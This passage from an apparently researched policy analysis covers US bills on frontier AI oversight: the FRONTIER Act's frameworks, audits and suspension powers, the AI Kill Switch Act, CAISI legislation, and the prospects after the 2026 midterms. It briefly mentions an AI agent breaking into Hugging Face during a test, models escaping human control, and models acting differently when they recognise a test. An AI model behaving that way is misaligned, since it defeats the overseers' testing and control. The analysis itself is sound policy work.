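Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and if it ended, the duty to take part would have no practical effect. The bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes. In mid-2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's September 2025 referral to the Senate commerce committee as the latest action.

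The idea has some support elsewhere in the Senate. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a broad AI bill with a section on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and another on the obligation to participate.

### The FRONTIER Act's minimum standards

The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), follows much of California's SB 53. It would require large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework, and to publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This would cover a well-funded start-up whose revenue is too low for SB 53's main duties to apply.

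The main addition is a federal minimum for frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue regulations on what every framework must contain, including how a developer assesses dangerous capabilities. Those regulations could probably require specific tests, because the bill also requires developers to carry out their frameworks and, under *Loper Bright*, courts still respect discretion that Congress expressly gives an agency. Both points would count against a developer who argued that the power to set a document's contents does not include the power to order experiments.

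An outside auditor would check every year whether a large developer had followed its framework. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. That organization would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only in-house.

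The bill would treat safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a strange standard for a safety check, because a verifier might have to weigh possible cures for disease against a small chance of a pandemic. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommended corrections, but the bill does not clearly require it to make them. The main pressure to do so would be public embarrassment, because the developer would have to publish the verifier's report with redactions.

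The bill would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed in California by requiring a developer to report a loss of control over its model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, also wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

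A reluctant administration could still weaken the law. The verification duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first suitable organization, so it would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed none. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. But state attorneys general could sue for penalties, which they cannot do under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

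In exchange, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. This would probably displace most of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although a state could argue that a law already in force is not "new". The bill sets no later start date for preemption but gives developers a year to publish their federal frameworks, so a large developer might have no enforceable duty to keep a framework during that year. California's nuisance and deception suit against OpenAI could probably continue, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers.

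### Powers to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order before completing the full written finding, but that order would last at most 45 days. Within that time, the developer could get a hearing and see all the information the secretary had relied on. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings.

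Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A developer would be offline for weeks before a judge could hear any other challenge, though it would still have far more procedural protection than Anthropic had in June 2026. A federal trial court in Washington would review final orders under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard. The Export Control Reform Act bars companies from using that standard to challenge an export-control letter.

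Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In Justice Jackson's terms, a president who used another route would be acting against the expressed will of Congress. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed for that reason, so an export-control letter that cited the danger of foreign spies obtaining a model might fall outside it.

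The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, concerns models already in use. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and would require them to be able to shut those systems down. After a serious incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to challenge the order in the appeals court in Washington.

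A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argues that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes human control. But the bill would not let officials act on a bad test result before anything had gone wrong. It also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers an agent that broke into Hugging Face during a test. The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the agent had already left the test when it broke in.

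If a finished model gave a novice useful help with a nerve agent, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would still let the developer release it after cooperating with the testers. The FRONTIER Act would also allow the release unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would apply only if something went wrong after the release. The EU's rules are stricter than all three bills because the Commission can order a model off the market over a serious concern that falls short of an emergency.

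### CAISI in statute and the White House framework

Bills on CAISI have made more progress because they require less of companies. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25, 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI would evaluate advanced models and develop voluntary standards and tests. The section establishing the center would expire five years after enactment, according to PolicyRisk. Until then, CAISI would be better protected from reorganization by a president than it is now.

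Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, have a similar proposal. The Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) describes a center that would promote voluntary standards and create testbeds with the national laboratories. Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would provide more money, $100 million a year for three years. None of these proposals would let the center require a company to provide a model.

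In the legislative framework it published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that burden AI development but did not propose a testing duty in return. It also recommended against a new federal regulator for AI. On frontier models, it mainly asked that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand what the models can do, and that they consult developers about the risks.

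Congress often attaches unrelated measures to the annual defense bill because it passes every year. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Neither version is known to contain a general testing requirement for frontier developers. A separate bipartisan Senate proposal would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would affect companies because they sell to the military, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

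### Arguments over compulsory tests

Opponents fear that a testing program would expand. Chemical Facility Security News calls the Hawley-Blumenthal bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. The senators could reply that the program expires and that they want evidence before Congress decides how to regulate. But the fear has some basis in the bill, which tells the Energy Department to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

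Cost is a weaker objection. When Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, some Republicans said regulation could undermine innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The pair's later bill applies its heaviest duties only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and a few evaluations would cost such companies very little. Delay could cost them much more. If a department with no new money had to test every frontier model, companies might wait weeks for its report, or release their models without it, which would make the test pointless. Congress could avoid this by charging developers fees, as New York does.

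Collecting the weights and code of every leading American model in one department would also create a security risk, because it would make the department a major target for spies. The Energy Department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, but testing models where they already are is safer. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require that audits take place on their premises.

Tests can also miss things. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and users may discover new abilities months after it passes. These limits are a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason not to test, since a failed test still reveals a real danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith rather than verifiable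 evidence. When testing is voluntary and the results are secret, the public has to rely on that faith.

Foreign models are a harder problem. A Chinese developer could post its weights online without taking part in any American program, and the US government would struggle to collect a fine from it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, an American company that only hosted those weights might not count as a developer. Testing would reduce the danger from American models, which are currently the most capable, but Americans could still download untested foreign ones.

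One safety group objected that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another called blocking state action "a generational mistake", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Subramanyam responds that the FRONTIER Act is imperfect but can pass. That is a reasonable argument for accepting weaker audits than advocates want, but it does less to justify permanent preemption, which would prevent states from filling the gaps if the federal rules proved too weak. The June draft would at least have ended its preemption after three years.

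### After the November elections

House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

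Democrats will then control both houses, which Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks makes strong AI legislation much more likely. But President Trump can veto any bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

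A testing law therefore probably needs Trump's consent, and some of his allies are looking for a version he could sign. Sean Spicer, his former press secretary, urges Republicans to write the September accord into law (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). A law would make the accord's promises legally binding, but Congress would first have to make them much more specific.

The new majority can also put pressure on the administration without passing a standalone testing law. In *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Franzen (2026) expects the majority to use investigations and spending negotiations. A committee could subpoena the secret review framework or the results of CAISI's tests. Democrats could attach a testing duty to a defense or spending bill, which Trump would find harder to veto.
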